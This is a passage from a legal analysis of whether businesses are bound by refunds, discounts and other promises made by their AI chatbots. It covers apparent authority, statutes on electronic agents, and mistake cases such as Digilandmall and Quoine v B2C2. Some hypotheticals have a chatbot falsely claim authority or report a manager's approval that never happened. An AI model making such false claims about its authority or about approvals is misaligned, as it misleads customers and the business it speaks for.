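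In the sofa example this uncertainty doesn't matter, because the second condition protects the shopper. Nothing about the answer would have told a reasonable person that the retailer had not planned it. The outcome would be different if the shopper worked in the retailer's pricing department and knew that no such scheme existed. (Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2*, about trades at about 250 times the market price, turned on a similar question of knowledge.)

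Article 8 is optional and appears in square brackets, for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. UNCITRAL reports concern during the drafting that a separate provision was unnecessary and might interfere with domestic contract law. The drafters also considered a rule for working out a company's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it put the system into operation. They left that rule out, so judges will have to decide which facts matter in each case.

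The Model Law has had little effect so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, issued on 1 September 2026, has no column for it and so lists no adoptions, though a country may have adopted it without notifying the Commission. By comparison, UNCITRAL reports that 88 states have legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce.

Countries may adopt rules on automated contracting indirectly, through the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which also covers the subject, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Businesses can also write similar rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted with UNCITRAL's collaboration, provides terms for that purpose. The draft covers dealings between businesses, so it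 would not help the sofa buyer, and the European Law Institute had not approved it as of May 2026.

### South Africa and India

South Africa's 2002 statute favours the customer more clearly than the American ones. According to the consultancy ITLawCo, a company that uses an electronic agent is presumed to be bound by the resulting contract even if nobody reviewed what the program did, but the other party is bound only if they had a chance to review the terms.

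India's Information Technology Act 2000 is closer to the American approach. *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* (Patel, 2026) explains that, under section 10A, a contract is not unenforceable merely because the parties made it electronically. Section 11 attributes an electronic record to a person if it came from an information system that the person, or someone acting for them, had programmed "to operate automatically". The section requires only that someone programmed the system to run automatically, so a retailer would probably fail if it argued that it never programmed its chatbot to offer refunds.

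### What the company's conduct communicates

Even without a statute, a court can start from the objective test, which gives more weight to a party's words and conduct than to its private intentions. The retailer chose to have a chatbot deal with its customers. Three older cases show how courts have reasoned about similar choices.

In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), nobody doubted that a driver had a contract with the company that ran a London car park, although he had dealt only with a ticket machine at the entrance. He was later seriously injured in the car park. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded liability for injury, but the English Court of Appeal held that the company could not rely on the exclusion because it had not done enough to bring it to his attention in time. Lord Denning explained that the owner of such a machine makes an offer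 by holding it out as ready for use, and the customer accepts by using it. Lord Justice Megaw preferred not to decide exactly when the contract was made, so this analysis was not the view of the whole court.

However, the car park's operator had set the charges and conditions in advance. Denning observed that a customer could protest to the machine and it would "remain unmoved". A chatbot might respond to a protest with a better offer. *Thornton* is therefore good support for the idea that a company can make an offer with no employee present, but it offers little guidance on offers composed by the software itself.

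In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed when he had an accident. He paid the premium afterwards, and the computer reinstated his policy from a date before the accident. State Farm argued that this was a computer mistake, but the court attributed it to the insurer's staff and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court held that State Farm had waived its right to refuse reinstatement because it already had the information that would have justified a refusal.

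The result helps the sofa buyer, but the court's reasoning fits a chatbot less well. The court assumed that a computer does only what its programmers direct, and that any error is therefore human. No one directed the retailer's chatbot to offer £400. The retailer's staff decided to let it answer questions about refunds without checking the answers, and a court could treat that as the human error. But if they tested the chatbot thoroughly first, it is harder to say anyone was at fault.

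In a 2012 flight-booking case (X ZR 37/12), the German Federal Court of Justice used a principle that does not depend on fault. A customer booked seats for two people on an airline's website. He did not yet know who would travel with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown") into the second passenger's name fields. The site had warned that customers could not change names later. The system confirmed the booking, and the airline collected the fare but then refused to let him add a name.

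The court held that the parties had made no contract for the second seat. It reasoned that a declaration sent through a computer system comes from the person or company using the system, not from the system itself. Its meaning depends on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith, rather than on how the software is likely to process it. A person at the airline would have seen that "still unknown" was not a name, and the customer could tell that the airline did not want to carry unnamed passengers.

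This reasoning applies easily to language models because it does not depend on how the system produced its words. A court would treat the retailer as having said "you will get £400 back" and ask what a reasonable shopper could understand from it. But the case also shows that a company is not always bound by what its machine accepts, since the customer lost even though the airline's system had confirmed the booking.

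### Does it matter that nobody wrote the words?

In its 1999 comment, the US National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but thought that machines might learn to act autonomously "within the useful life of this Act". It quoted Allen and Widdison's *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996) on computers that could learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of these abilities.

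The definition can cover a language model with little stretching. The drafters' explanation that intention comes from the programming and use of the machine is harder to apply. When an airline's software sets fares, the airline may not know today's price, but it chose the formula. Gilbert + Tobin treat that choice as enough for the airline to intend the price. A retailer that installs a language model has chosen no formula for refunds, so its intention has to come mostly from its decision to use the system.

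Some scholars think this decision is enough. Mik, in *From Automation to Autonomy* (2020), argues that the supposed problems largely do not exist. A program is still a tool, however sophisticated it becomes, and the law can find the operator's intention in the decision to use it. On this view, a company that lets a chatbot talk to its customers accepts the risk that the chatbot will say something unwelcome.

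Oliver, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, reaches a similar result by different reasoning. On this theory, a person who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. The person doesn't know the terms but intends to be bound by them. An advantage of this theory is that courts never have to ask what a program believed or intended.

The opposing argument starts from the idea that people owe contractual duties because they have chosen to take them on. A retailer that installs a chatbot chooses to have it answer customers' questions and perhaps offer ordinary discounts, but not to have it offer a refund scheme that nobody at the company has thought of. Allen and Widdison argued that treating a computer as a mere means of communication becomes a fiction once it can work out terms for itself, although the law might keep the fiction for convenience.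 Scholz, also quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, argues that a company's vague instructions to its algorithm cannot supply the objectively shown intention that a contractual promise needs. A retailer that tells its chatbot only to "be helpful to customers" has given it very vague instructions.

Most of these critics still want to hold companies responsible. Bellia, in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001), thought that established contract doctrine gave no clear answer, and looked at why promises are enforced at all. Kerr, in *Spirits in the Material World* (1999), proposed borrowing rules from agency law without treating the software as a person. Scholz likewise describes algorithms as "constructive agents" of the company. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which legal theory justifies holding companies responsible, and it affects the outcome only when a chatbot says something well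 outside its normal job.

A court could instead look for the intention to contract in the software itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation* (2025) sets out six conditions that an AI system would have to meet before it could take part in making contracts in its own right, including acting on its own intentions, sharing goals with people and accepting that a contract commits it to others. These conditions are demanding, and a court that required them would have to examine the inner workings of a chatbot to settle a dispute over a £400 refund. Even if the chatbot met them, that would not show that the retailer had agreed to anything.

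No one at the retailer chose the refund, as the critics say, but the objective test has never required a company to choose the particular term. If an employee mistypes a price and a customer reasonably accepts it, the company can be bound by a figure that nobody intended. The chatbot's answer was also partly foreseeable. No one could have predicted its exact words, but false statements about refunds are a well-known kind of error, and the retailer was in a much better position than the shopper to prevent them.

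A better objection is that the objective test seems to assume what it is supposed to prove. The test depends on what the retailer's words and conduct communicated, but the retailer denies that the chatbot's answer was its own. The obvious link between the retailer and that answer is the retailer's conduct in putting the chatbot on its website and inviting customers to ask about its products. A reasonable shopper would understand from this that the chatbot gives the retailer's terms.

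That understanding has limits, which is why Oliver's open offer goes too far. No reasonable shopper thinks that a furniture shop has agreed to whatever its chatbot proposes. A refund on a sofa is well within what a retailer's sales chatbot is there to discuss. But if the chatbot offered to buy the shopper's house, the shopper could not hold the retailer to it, because the retailer had done nothing to suggest that it bought houses that way. The Hangzhou court's refusal to enforce a general-purpose app's promise makes sense on the same basis.

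Like the Hamm ruling, an American decision outside contract law points towards treating AI systems as tools. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over an AI agent's access to Amazon's computers. Patel reports that the court regarded the agent as a tool and held that the user who directed it was the one gaining access. The case is continuing. The court did not have to decide whether a machine's unplanned promise was a contract term, and no American court appears to have applied section 14 to a promise that a language model composed.

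## When does apparent authority arise, and does it fit software?

Courts often use apparent authority to decide how far a company is bound by what its human staff promise. Under this doctrine, a customer at the refunds desk may get more than the assistant's £50 limit allows. Customers can't see a chatbot's limits either, so the doctrine looks useful there too. But judges developed it for people, and lawyers disagree about whether it can apply to a program.

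### The American and English tests

Apparent authority has two elements under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency. The third party must reasonably believe that the actor may act for the principal, and that belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys its intentions to others, such as giving someone a job title. The section applies to an agent "or other actor", so it can cover someone the principal never made an agent.

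The leading English case is *Freeman and Lockyer v. Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). Kapoor, a property developer, had set up a company with a partner to buy and resell an estate. The board never appointed him managing director, but it knew that he was acting as one and let him carry on. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them because he had no authority to hire anyone. The architects won in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for holding a company to a contract in this way:

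1. Someone represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract for the company.
2. Whoever made that representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the matters the contract dealt with.
3. The representation induced the outsider to make the contract.
4. Nothing in the company's constitution prevented it from making such a contract or from delegating the power to make it.

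The architects met all four conditions. The board had power to run the company, and by letting Kapoor act as managing director it represented that he could do what managing directors of property companies normally do, which includes hiring architects. Legislation has since removed most of the fourth condition's effect.

### What the company must have done

The company doesn't have to say expressly that someone has authority. Diplock thought the most common representation was by conduct, when a principal lets an agent carry on part of its business with outsiders. Anyone who knows of this may assume the agent has the powers usual for the job. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had made much the same point in 1891. Barnes (2021) quotes his view that employing an agent leads the public to understand that the agent has "certain powers".

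In a later English case, the chief executive of Doncaster Racecourse Ltd signed an agreement with Racing UK, a horse-racing broadcaster. Doncaster's council argued that the agreement did not bind it, because nobody had authority to sign on its behalf. According to Maitland Chambers' *Racing UK Ltd v (1) Doncaster Racecourse Ltd*, the judge agreed that the chief executive had no actual authority, but held that the council was bound because it had represented by its conduct that he did, and Racing UK had relied on this.

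For a chatbot, the relevant conduct is mostly how the company presents it. A retailer that puts a chat window on its refunds page, under the heading "Ask us about your refund", has suggested that the chatbot can deal with refunds. The company's past behaviour matters too. If the retailer has twice honoured vouchers that its AI agent issued by mistake, a customer who knows this has more reason to believe that a third is valid.

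Diplock's second condition is usually met for chatbots, since someone with authority over the website normally approves them. It might not be met if a junior employee connected an experimental chatbot to a public page without permission. In a Gibraltar case reported by Gibraltar Laws, a man who held no office in a company consented to another man confirming a deal for it. The court held that the first man had no authority to hold the second out as the company's agent. The retailer could likewise argue that nobody with the necessary authority had presented the chatbot to customers. That argument would weaken quickly if managers noticed the chatbot and left it running.

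### The customer's belief and reliance

The customer must actually believe that the agent has authority, and the belief must be reasonable. A court will consider what someone in the agent's position usually does, how unusual or large the transaction is, and what the customer already knows. A published notice can also limit what the customer can reasonably believe. The £400 sofa refund meets this test fairly easily if the retailer uses the chatbot to answer questions about prices and refunds. It would be harder to believe that the same chatbot could sell a hotel chain 500 sofas on two years' credit.

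English law also requires reliance, but entering into the contract because of the representation is enough. American courts are less consistent. Section 2.03 of the Restatement does not mention reliance, but the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, for federal courts in the western states, requires the claimant to have justifiably relied on the principal's representation to their detriment. Wade (2007), in *The Double Doctrine Agent*, calls courts' use of apparent authority, apparent agency and agency by estoppel "inconsistent and confusing, at best". An American customer would therefore be wise to prove a loss even where the Restatement doesn't require one. The sofa buyer can, because they gave up a rival's £900 offer.

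### Implied authority, estoppel and ratification

Implied authority is part of actual authority, so it depends on what authority the principal gave the agent and exists even if the customer doesn't know about it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. The agent may choose one, because nobody can spell out every detail of a task.

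Crockford and Ryan (2025), in *AI agents*, imagine a company that instructs its AI agent to handle queries on its website and encourage sales. The AI agent then offers a customer a special discount that the company would not typically give. Crockford and Ryan explain this through both implied and apparent authority, and apparent authority is the better explanation. A visitor to the website is likely to conclude that the AI agent represents the company and that the offer is genuine, which would be apparent authority. Their argument for implied authority is that the AI agent "believed" the discount was part of encouraging sales, which seems doubtful. Under the Restatement, actual authority does depend on the agent's reasonable belief, but it is far from clear that a program has beliefs in the legal sense. In English law the usual question is what the instructions reasonably include, and an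 instruction to encourage sales doesn't normally include discounts that the company doesn't usually give.

Estoppel can help a customer when the company has made no manifestation that the agent has authority. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a company may be liable if it carelessly causes a customer to believe that a transaction is on the company's account, or if it knows of that mistaken belief, and that others may act on it, but takes no reasonable steps to correct it. The customer must have changed position to their detriment. The distinction between estoppel and apparent authority is less clear in England, where courts generally treat apparent authority as a kind of estoppel.

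Ratification happens when a principal approves something that an agent has already done without authority. Suppose a manager at the retailer reads the chat log before the sofa is delivered, sees the £400 promise, and writes to the shopper that the refund is on its way. The retailer has then adopted the promise and can't later argue that the chatbot had no authority to make it. Ratification requires a person who knows the important facts to accept the promise, by words or conduct, so a payment system that sends out a refund automatically would not ratify it. The retailer also can't ratify only the parts of a deal that it likes.

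### "I am authorised to approve this"

An agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. The third party's belief that the agent has authority must be traceable to the principal. In the words of the Ninth Circuit's instruction, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Otherwise a liar could bind any company to any promise, and the company couldn't protect itself.

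The House of Lords applied this rule in *Armagas v. Mundogas* (1986). Mundogas sold a ship to Armagas, and Mundogas's chartering manager signed an agreement to hire it back for three years. Armagas knew that he had no general authority to agree to such a long hire, but he had led it to believe, falsely, that his superiors had specially approved this one. He was taking a bribe. Armagas lost because Mundogas itself had done nothing to suggest that he had special approval. Lord Keith thought it would be very unusual for an agent known to lack authority for a type of deal to have apparent authority for a single deal of that type.

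*First Energy v. Hungarian International Bank* (1993) qualifies the rule. First Energy asked the senior manager of the bank's Manchester office for finance for some of its projects. He told First Energy that he could not approve the finance himself, but later sent a letter offering it, which First Energy accepted. Head office had not approved the offer, but the Court of Appeal held the bank to it. Although the manager had no apparent authority to approve finance, he did have apparent authority to tell customers that the bank had approved it, because passing on such decisions is a normal part of a senior branch manager's job. Lord Justice Steyn thought it unrealistic to expect a customer to ring head office to check.

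The two cases are hard to distinguish because both managers were known to lack the power they needed, and both indicated that someone else had approved the deal. They differ in what the principals had done. The bank had put its manager in a post where customers would expect him to report its decisions, while Mundogas had not done the equivalent for its chartering manager.

Suppose the retailer states on its website that refunds above £50 need a manager's approval. A shopper asks the chatbot for a £400 refund, and it replies, "I am authorised to approve this." The shopper should lose under *Armagas*, because the only evidence of the chatbot's authority is its own statement, which contradicts the website.

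Suppose instead that the website adds, "Our assistant will tell you the manager's decision here in the chat." The chatbot then writes, "The manager has approved your £400 refund," although no manager has seen the request. This is close to *First Energy*, because the retailer has chosen the chatbot to report decisions. If the website had promised the decision by email, the shopper would have had good reason to wait for the email.

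AI agents may soon carry proof of their authority that other computers can check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether such a credential could itself be a representation by the principal, even if it overstates what the principal allowed. It probably should count as one if the company issued it, because it would then resemble an employee's identity card more than an employee's own claim to have authority. A claim that a language model composes during a chat does not have that backing from the company.

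The rule against self-authorisation is harsher on a chatbot's customers because they have no agent to sue. A human agent who wrongly claims to have authority is usually personally liable to the third party, but, as Riedl and Desai point out, software can't face financial penalties in the same way. A chatbot's customer who fails to prove apparent authority has to find another claim against the company, such as negligent misrepresentation.

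### The objection that software is not a person

So far this section has applied the rules as if a chatbot could have apparent authority. The main objection is that it can't, and it has three steps:

1. Apparent authority is a power that an agent or other actor holds.
2. Only a person can be an agent or actor in this sense.
3. A chatbot is not a person, so it has no apparent authority.

The Restatement's commentary strongly supports this, because it treats programs as tools. It says that even an unanticipated malfunction in a program has the same legal consequences as a malfunction in any other tool.

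The second step is the most open to argument. A program can't consent to act for anyone, as a legal agent must, but apparent authority doesn't require a real agency relationship. Section 2.03 expressly covers actors who aren't agents, such as a former employee who still wears the uniform. Such an actor may never have agreed to anything, so a program's lack of consent can't be the obstacle. An objection to including software must instead assume that an "actor" has to be a person. That is a natural reading of a text from 2006, but the reasons for the rule don't obviously depend on it.

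There are three main replies. They disagree about which part of the objection matters.

**The chatbot's statements are the company's own.** One can accept the whole objection and still deny that it helps the company. On this view, a company is responsible for what it says, whatever equipment it uses to say it, and a chatbot is equipment. So when a chatbot promises £400, the company has promised £400, and there is no need to ask whether the chatbot had authority, just as no one asks whether a letter did. The Air Canada and Aesthetify rulings took roughly this approach to false statements of fact. DLA Piper describes the two cases as signs that judges will treat chatbot statements no differently from static content.

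A company would dispute the second premise, because nobody chose the chatbot's words the way a person chooses the words of a letter. The best response is again that the company chose to use the chatbot to deal with customers. But that response relies on the company's conduct and the customer's reasonable understanding, much as apparent authority does.

**Agency rules apply by analogy.** On this view, a chatbot is not a legal agent, but customers who deal with it need the same protection as if it were. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that apparent authority doctrine already covers chatbots and that courts need not recognise AI as a legal person. The argument has three premises. Apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe. A business that gives a chatbot its branding and an official customer-service role leads customers to believe that the chatbot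 speaks for it. The business is also better placed than its customers to prevent mistakes, because it chooses the system and can monitor it, while customers can't tell which promises the business has approved.

The first premise is sound, because both the American and the English tests depend on the principal and the third party, not on the agent's state of mind. The third also fits the purpose of agency law as Dalley explains it in *A Theory of Agency Law*, which is to let principals act through agents without escaping the consequences of their choices. A company that replaces its refund staff with software has made a similar choice. Chopra and White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could apply agency principles to programs without making them full legal persons. They pointed to Roman slaves, who had no legal personality but could make contracts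 for their masters.

The second premise is slightly weaker. A customer who knows they are talking to software may have no belief about its authority and may just assume that whatever appears in the chat window is the company's policy. If so, the analogy is a poor description of their state of mind, and the first reply describes it better.

**The law should recognise AI systems as legal agents.** The last reply is that programs can't be legal agents now, but the law should change so that they can. Its first premise is that the law decides who counts as a person. Blycha and colleagues note that companies are persons in law and can act as agents although they aren't human. The second premise is that an AI agent that negotiates, chooses and pays is doing an agent's work. The third is that, with recognition, the rest of agency law would apply too, including actual authority and the agent's own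 duties and liability.

That last premise is the weakest. An agent's duties are useful because someone can enforce them, and an AI system has no money to pay damages. Blycha and colleagues cite Hadfield and Koh's two models for making AI agents accountable. One ties each AI agent to a legally responsible human. The other gives it legal personhood and its own assets to pay a judgment. Under the first, the human or company pays, as would happen without recognition. Under the second, a sofa buyer who has a claim against the retailer gains little from being able to sue the AI agent too. The second model could even harm customers if it encouraged companies to leave the liability with an AI agent that had few assets.

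### Why the choice of theory matters

The first two replies lead to the same result for the ordinary £400 promise, but they can differ when the chatbot goes beyond its apparent job.

| What the chatbot promises | Under apparent authority | If the chatbot is the company's own voice |
|---|---|---|
| A help chat promises £400 back on a sofa | Probably binds the retailer | Probably binds the retailer |
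| A chat labelled "Track your delivery" promises £400 back on a sofa | Probably does not, because the label suggests no power over refunds | May well bind the retailer, if it reads as a serious offer |
| A help chat says it has special authority to give £400 in store credit, although store credit normally comes only from head office | Does not, if the chatbot's claim is the only evidence | May bind the retailer, unless the shopper knows the normal rule |
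| A help chat offers to buy the shopper's house | Does not | Does not, because no reasonable person would take it seriously |

The second row shows the difference most clearly. If the retailer published "£400 back on all sofas" on its delivery page, the words would be the retailer's own statement, and no court would ask whether the page had authority over refunds. If the chatbot is no different from a page, the retailer may owe the money. But if a human delivery clerk made the same promise by telephone, the retailer could argue that nobody had given the clerk apparent authority over prices.

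Under the company's-voice theory in the third row, the rule against self-authorisation no longer applies. That rule requires the principal, whose statements about authority count, to be separate from the agent, whose statements don't. If the chatbot is the retailer's voice, then "I have special authority" is the retailer's own statement, and a retailer could be more tightly bound by its software than by its staff.

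Supporters of the theory could call this fair. A customer can often tell that a delivery clerk is not a pricing manager, but has little idea how a company divides work between its programs. The company can also change every copy of its chatbot at once, which it can't do with its employees. But a company that gives a clerk's job to a program, with the same label and limits, seems to take on more liability merely because it automated the job.

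The gap is narrower than the table suggests, because a court that treats the chatbot as the company's voice still has to ask what a reasonable customer would understand. Under either theory, a prominent "Track your delivery" label should make a shopper wonder about an unexpected £400. But with apparent authority, the customer has to find something the company did that suggests the chatbot had the power to make this sort of promise. If the chatbot is treated as the company's voice, the customer can start with the promise itself, and the company has to explain why a reasonable customer shouldn't have believed it.

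The company's-voice theory seems to fit statements of fact better than apparent authority does, since a customer who asks about the rules wants to know what the company says, not how much authority the chatbot has. Apparent authority becomes more useful as AI agents take on particular jobs with visible limits. A business that tells customers "this assistant can approve refunds up to £100" can fairly expect that limit to be respected.

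### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement

England has no binding ruling on a chatbot's promise. The nearest thing to official guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted in consultation with academics and practitioners. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), it acknowledges that no English authority settles whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf of" a legal person.

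The statement nonetheless suggests several ways a business could become responsible for what a chatbot tells someone. The business might hold the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf. It might represent, openly or by implication, that the chatbot's statements are correct. Or it might adopt a statement after the chatbot has made it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that courts are likely to focus on the company using the chatbot, for example in customer service, and that the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to be making a statement to the chatbot's users.

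Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that a person who only passes on information as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A retailer would find it hard to rely on this view for its own refund chatbot, because it knows its refund rules and has asked customers to use the chatbot to learn them.

"Holding out" is the traditional language of apparent authority, so this part of the statement fits well with the reply by analogy. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, likewise argues that the principles for human statements should apply equally to machines. But the Taskforce was writing about false statements and the harm they cause. Whittaker lists "legal issues relating to AI contract formation" among the subjects the statement expressly excludes, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* shows that the January 2026 draft left them out too. The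 statement discusses contracts mainly as a way for businesses that build and use AI to divide the risk between them. The statement therefore supports the sofa buyer's claim for negligent misrepresentation, worth £100, but does not settle whether the £400 promise became a term of the sale.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects judges to consider the Taskforce's statement and find it persuasive, although it does not bind them. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* gives this some support, noting that English judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements. A judge deciding a contract claim could use the Taskforce's reasoning about holding out, but would have to take the further step from a false statement to a binding promise without its help.

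### Three harder cases

Suppose a retailer's help chat carries the retailer's logo, and a small line underneath says that an outside firm supplies the software. The line should make no difference, because customers can still see from the logo that the chatbot speaks for the retailer. It is harder to say how far the chatbot's apparent authority extends. If the chat window has a button that issues refunds, customers can see that the retailer has let the chatbot give them, which is stronger evidence of authority than any description of its role. A chat window that only answers questions and sends every refund request to a form suggests a smaller role. A customer would then do better to argue that the chatbot reported the retailer's refund policy than that it approved a refund.

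A second retailer calls its AI agent "Emma, Senior Sales Manager" and gives it a photograph of a woman at a desk. Real senior sales managers can often negotiate a discount, so a customer could reasonably believe that Emma can too. It doesn't matter that no such manager exists, because the retailer chose the title and displayed it. The customer's case is strongest if they think Emma is human, but the title still indicates Emma's role if they know it is software. If the retailer had called the AI agent only "Emma" and the language model had generated the title during the conversation, the title would be the supposed agent's own claim about its position. Under *Armagas*, that claim can't create authority, although a court that treated Emma's words as the retailer's own might decide otherwise.

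On an online marketplace, the difficulty is working out which company is the principal. Suppose a small furniture seller lists the £1,000 sofa on a large marketplace, and a chatbot beside the listing promises £400 back. If the seller installed the chatbot, the case is much like that of the branded help chat. If the marketplace added it to every listing, the shopper has to connect it to the seller in some other way, because the marketplace's conduct alone can't give the chatbot apparent authority to bind the seller. The representation of authority has to come from the seller or from someone authorised to make it on the seller's behalf.

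The seller might have given the marketplace that authority by accepting terms that let its chatbot answer for sellers. If the terms allow the chatbot only to repeat information from the listing, the £400 promise goes beyond them, but the seller has still allowed the marketplace to present the chatbot as answering for the seller. Without such terms, American law might still hold the seller liable by estoppel under section 2.05. The seller would have a weak defence if it learned that shoppers were relying on refunds the chatbot had invented, but said nothing and kept taking orders.

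The shopper could instead pursue the marketplace, which runs the chatbot. The marketplace would reply that it was not selling the sofa and that any reasonable shopper would have assumed the refund came from the seller. Riedl and Desai point out that it matters in agency law whether third parties know about the principal, because they need to know whom they are dealing with, and that computer scientists have largely neglected the issue. If neither the listing nor the chatbot identifies who is making the promise, each company can say the other made it. The shopper's best claim against the marketplace may then be that it carelessly gave false information about someone else's prices.

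## Is a promise binding if the customer knew it was wrong or talked the chatbot into it?

The sofa buyer in the earlier sections honestly and reasonably believed the chatbot. Some customers instead notice that a price must be wrong and order before the company corrects it, or press a chatbot until it offers something absurd. Contract law gives companies several defences against such customers.

### Mistakes the customer knows about

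A company that misprices something is normally bound by the price, because under the objective test its words count, not its private intention. But a customer who knows that the company didn't mean what it said can't enforce those words. Lawyers call this a unilateral mistake, where one side makes an error about an important term and the other side knows. In the classic English case, *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The buyer knew that the trade priced skins by the piece, as the two sides had done in their own negotiations. The court held that there was no contract.

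The best-known online example comes from Singapore. On 8 January 2003, a man at Digilandmall, an online seller of computer equipment, accidentally uploaded made-up numbers from a training session to the live websites. The price of a commercial laser printer fell from S$3,854 to S$66, and its description became "55". Nobody at the company noticed for almost five days, by which time 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers.

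In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), six friends sued a company that refused to deliver 1,606 printers they had ordered between about 2 a.m. and 4.30 a.m. one night. They would have paid S$105,996 for printers worth nearly S$6.2 million. Judge V. K. Rajah of the Singapore High Court dismissed their claims.

Rajah thought the company would normally have been bound, since it had programmed the system that automatically confirmed the orders. The company won because the buyers knew the price was wrong, and the evidence of this was unusually good. When a friend suggested in an online chat that someone had posted the wrong price, the first buyer replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He later emailed 54 people to say that he didn't know if the price was an error and hoped it would still be S$66 when they looked. Several of the buyers searched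 for the printer's usual price and found it was around US$2,000. They told the court they had been too busy thinking about profits to suspect a mistake, but Rajah pointed out that they couldn't have estimated their profits without knowing the real price.

Judges call this "snapping up" an offer. According to the High Court, the typical sign is haste, because the buyer fears the seller will notice the error. The size of the order also matters, so someone who bought a printer for their own use might not be snapping up the offer. If a mistake attracts many buyers, a court might presume they knew about it unless they show otherwise.

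The seller could use this defence even though it had been careless, since most mistakes involve some carelessness. A retailer that tested its chatbot badly could therefore still use it against a customer who knew the chatbot was wrong.

### How much must the customer have known?

Rajah thought a contract could be void, meaning it never existed, if a reasonable person would have realised there was a mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that the six friends had no contract, but held that a unilateral mistake makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew of it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge, so a customer with a "real reason" to suspect a mistake takes a risk by not asking. A court can also infer what a customer knew from what any reasonable person would have realised, so an implausible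 denial is of little use.

If the customer didn't know the promise was a mistake but should have, and also behaved unconscionably, a Singapore court can still set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law. English judges seem to doubt that they have this power, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's review of the cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

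North American law is more generous to the side that made the mistake. In British Columbia, where Moffatt sued Air Canada, the Court of Appeal said in 1999 that judges could set aside a contract if one party knew or ought to have known of the other's mistake and snapped up the offer. In the United States, section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts usually lets a party escape a contract because of a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it.

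If a shopper had read the retailer's refund rules, realised that the chatbot was wrong about the £400 and ordered the sofa anyway, they would probably lose the refund in all these places. What would happen to the rest of the sale is less clear. If the contract is void, the shopper returns the sofa and gets the £1,000 back. But Rajah noted that in unusual cases a court can enforce the terms that the mistaken side intended. The shopper would then keep the sofa at full price.

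### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

In the printer case, people exploited a person's error. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, two programs made the contracts with each other in the middle of the night.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was by far the biggest regular trader on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing orders, and over the next six days the exchange began to run out of offers to trade Ether for Bitcoin. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that always needed a price to work from. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had therefore programmed in a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, compared with a normal rate of about 0.04, in case the market emptied.

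On 19 April the thin market caused Quoine's software to flag two customers who had borrowed Ether as at risk of default. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

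B2C2 won in the Singapore Court of Appeal by four judges to one. The majority emphasised that both programs were deterministic: they always gave the same output for the same input. When such programs make a contract, the court should ask what the programmer knew. Knowledge gained at any time up to the moment of the contract counts, so someone who discovers a mistake after writing the program and leaves it running to profit from it can't plead ignorance.

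The programmer doesn't have to foresee the exact error. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price.

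The majority also held that nobody had made a mistake about the terms, because both programs had done exactly what they were designed to do. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a mistake about the circumstances of a trade does not make the contract void.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, accepted that the contracts were not void, but would have let Quoine set them aside in equity. He thought any human trader who saw these trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 realised this when it looked the next morning, and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance therefore asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances as the trades happened. The majority called a similar test, an imaginary meeting on a trading floor, "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to deal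 through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

The majority's rule makes automated trades more certain, but it also lets a firm keep a windfall from its software that it would probably have had to give up if an employee had made the same trade.

### What if nobody set the price?

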